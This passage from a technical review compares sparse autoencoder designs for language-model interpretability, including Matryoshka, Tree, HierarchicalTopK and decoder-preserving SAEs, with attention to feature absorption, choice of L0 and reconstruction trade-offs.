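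Bussmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Giving less weight to the smaller dictionaries improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption. Using ten nested dictionaries instead of five reduced absorption a little further but considerably worsened the predictions and the automated interpretability score.

Even with nesting, SAEs may learn different features in separate training runs or at different L0 values, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

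### Tree SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general latents to fire alongside specific ones but doesn't record which ones belong together. The Tree SAE of Cao and colleagues builds these relations into the code. It arranges latents in layers and can assign a latent to a parent in an earlier layer. The child's weight becomes zero whenever its parent is inactive. If the latent for "short" is a child of the latent for "starts with S", it can't fire without its parent, so absorption between the two is impossible.

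As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, one from the tree's first layer alone, one from the first two layers, and so on. A fixed tree would leave many latents attached to parents that rarely fire, so during training the method moves latents that have been silent for more than 10 million tokens to parents whose inputs are still poorly reconstructed.

Cao and colleagues compared four designs on GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80.

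| Design | Reconstruction | Absorption and splitting | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Worse than Tree | More than Tree | More than Tree |
| Matryoshka | Worse than Tree | About the same as Tree | Slightly less than Tree |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Most | Most |

Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst latents, much as in SynthSAEBench. But the Tree SAE did better than TopK on every measure in the table, so better features don't have to come with worse reconstruction. One possible reason is that the gate makes encoding easier, since a child latent only has to distinguish its concept from other cases of the parent's concept, not from all other text.

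Tree SAEs also contained many more valid parent–child pairs than the other designs. Cao and colleagues counted a pair as valid if both decoder directions were among the five closest to the child's concept, as measured by a linear probe. This result is weaker evidence because they designed the Tree SAE to meet that condition.

The tree structure has drawbacks. A latent in the fourth layer may need three others to fire with it, which uses up four of the active latents allowed under the L0 limit. Tree SAEs also have more latents that never fire than other designs, and some of their parent-child pairs are still unrelated in meaning.

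A strict tree may also be the wrong structure. "Lily" is a female name and also starts with L, but a latent in a Tree SAE can have only one parent. When Bussmann and colleagues drew trees from ordinary SAEs, they found that some specific latents had several suitable parents. Other concepts overlap without either containing the other, such as "starts with S" and the latent for "st" that had absorbed it. If that latent were a child of "starts with S", it could no longer fire on "isStatic", which doesn't start with S.

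### One SAE for many values of L0

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, avoid choosing a single L0 before training. Their SAE, called HierarchicalTopK, minimises

(1/K) × Σ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²,

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstruction from the j latents with the largest weights on that input, and j runs from 1 to K. A Matryoshka SAE leaves out latents according to their place in the dictionary, while this one leaves out those that fire most weakly on the current input.

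At every L0 up to 128, one SAE trained with the new loss on Gemma 2 2B with K = 128 reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for a particular L0. Users can therefore choose L0 after training. An ordinary SAE trained at 128 adapts poorly to a lower L0, partly because many of its latents then almost never fire. The new loss adds hardly any training time.

The new method's automated interpretability score was almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, whereas ordinary SAEs scored lower at 128. The method seems to avoid this drop, but the score may overstate how interpretable its latents are. Balagansky and colleagues report that these latents tend to fire less often than those of ordinary SAEs with the same L0, and the automated score tends to be higher for rare latents.

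HierarchicalTopK could also encourage absorption or composition. On "short", separate latents for the letter and the word leave an error of 1 if only one latent can be used, and none if both can. A single merged latent leaves no error in either case, so the loss terms for small j favour merging. Every L0 in the training range is below the 200 or so that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest for Gemma. In their toy experiment with two L0 values, hedging disappeared only when the higher value had much more weight, but HierarchicalTopK weights all values equally. Balagansky and colleagues showed that an SAE can work well at many L0 values by the usual measures, but those measures can't detect merged features. They did not test for absorption or hedging.

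### Letting the number of active latents vary

In the toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, JumpReLU SAEs settled close to the true L0 under many different penalties. This reduces the risk of choosing a wrong L0, but only if researchers accept the value the SAE settles on instead of tuning the penalty to reach a target L0. Giving each latent its own threshold also doesn't stop the sparsity penalty from rewarding absorption.

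Other methods choose how many features to use for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity from its activation, then sets this number, k, between a minimum and a maximum based on the estimate. Researchers still have to set both limits, and a text that seems complex doesn't necessarily activate more features. *SoftSAE* instead learns the number during training. Its reconstruction is competitive, but it requires more computation.

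Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, derive the number from the size of the activation. If the active features are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x‖² = sum of the squared feature strengths.

Their SAE therefore sets the number of latents so that the squared weights add up to roughly the squared length of the activation. It reconstructs about as well as a TopK SAE and doesn't require tuning k.

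The rule is less accurate when features overlap. In the example with four latents in three dimensions, the activation was (2, 2, 3), with a squared length of 17. The sparser code had weights of 3 and 2, whose squares add up to 13. The other 4 comes from the overlap of 1/3 between the two directions, which adds 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/3. Someone judging by size alone would look for another latent even though the code was already exact.

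Lee and colleagues prove a limit on this error, but it is too loose to help at realistic sizes. With a largest overlap of 0.15 and 16,384 latents, it allows any sum above the squared length. Random overlaps largely cancel out, so the typical error for 34 equally strong features in 768 dimensions would be about 5 percent. But overlaps between correlated features may not cancel.

The length-matching rule could also make a narrow dictionary worse. A feature missing from the dictionary still adds to the activation's length when it is present, so the SAE may activate unrelated latents to make up the difference, and good reconstruction wouldn't reveal this. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy model, the best L0 for a narrow dictionary was lower than the true number of features, and matching the length would tend to push L0 above that best value.

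### Keeping what a probe can read

The methods described so far aim to improve the latents. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) instead aims to preserve the information that linear probes can read from the whole reconstruction. "Decoder" in the title means a linear probe that predicts some property from an activation, not the part of the SAE that produces the reconstruction. Researchers fit one probe to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then measure how much their predictions differ. The training loss is the usual reconstruction error plus this difference, averaged over many random prediction targets.

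Two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error and L0 but distort different properties. Suppose one activation has property A at strength 1 and another has property B at strength 1. One SAE returns 1.5 for A and the correct value for B, while a second returns the correct value for A and 1.5 for B. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and an L0 of 1, but the first distorts the output of a probe for A and the second distorts the output of a probe for B.

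The new term also makes strong signals less dominant. Under squared error, leaving out a direction with 100 times the variance adds 100 times as much error. The harm to probes levels off once a signal is easy to read, so with a typical setting the same difference in variance might increase it only about fourfold, from 0.25 to 0.98.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with the new term used for only one SAE in each pair. The two SAEs in a pair had almost the same reconstruction error and L0, but the new term reduced the difference in probe predictions by 10.6 to 11.4 percent. About two thirds of random targets clearly improved and about a tenth clearly got worse. The new term made each training step about 21 percent slower.

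The benefits for other uses were mixed:

- On ordinary text, GPT-2's predictions with the new reconstructions were 1 to 3 percent closer to its original predictions, as measured by KL divergence.
- On sentences where the model has to complete the text with the right person's name, its accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points.
- In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the new term.

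The results on names can occur because the new term refits its probes to the reconstruction, while the rest of the language model can't adapt to the reconstruction. End-to-end SAEs address that problem by training on the model's output. The Pythia result fits the method's purpose of preserving information in the reconstruction without requiring any one latent to represent it.

Researchers can also choose which properties the loss should protect. On artificial data, training an SAE to protect a chosen group of properties reduced the distortion of probes for that group by 25 percent, with no loss of reconstruction quality. This ties the training goal directly to a use, but researchers must specify the properties in advance, so it helps least when they want to use an SAE to find concepts they haven't thought of.

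### A wrong goal or an incomplete one?

These results are better evidence that sparsity is an incomplete goal than that it is a wrong one. Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption than BatchTopK SAEs with the same L0, and Deshpande's SAEs preserved more information that probes could use at nearly the same L0 and reconstruction error. Both improvements came from adding a requirement while keeping the codes sparse. Without sparsity, the rotation problem would return, and many different dictionaries would reconstruct the activations equally well.

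These results make it harder to justify ranking designs by the sparsity–reconstruction curve. Matching Pursuit and Tree SAEs both achieved a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but the latents were worse for Matching Pursuit and better for Tree SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs had a worse trade-off than BatchTopK but did better at editing facts and sparse probing, so their advantage isn't limited to the absorption test.

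Each added requirement depends on an assumption about the network. A nested loss assumes that general concepts are useful on their own, a tree assumes that each specific concept has one parent, and matching the length assumes that features hardly overlap. A requirement can improve the features where its assumption is true but distort them elsewhere. Nobody knows which of these assumptions hold throughout a large language model, so good results on spelling may not carry over to concepts with a different structure.
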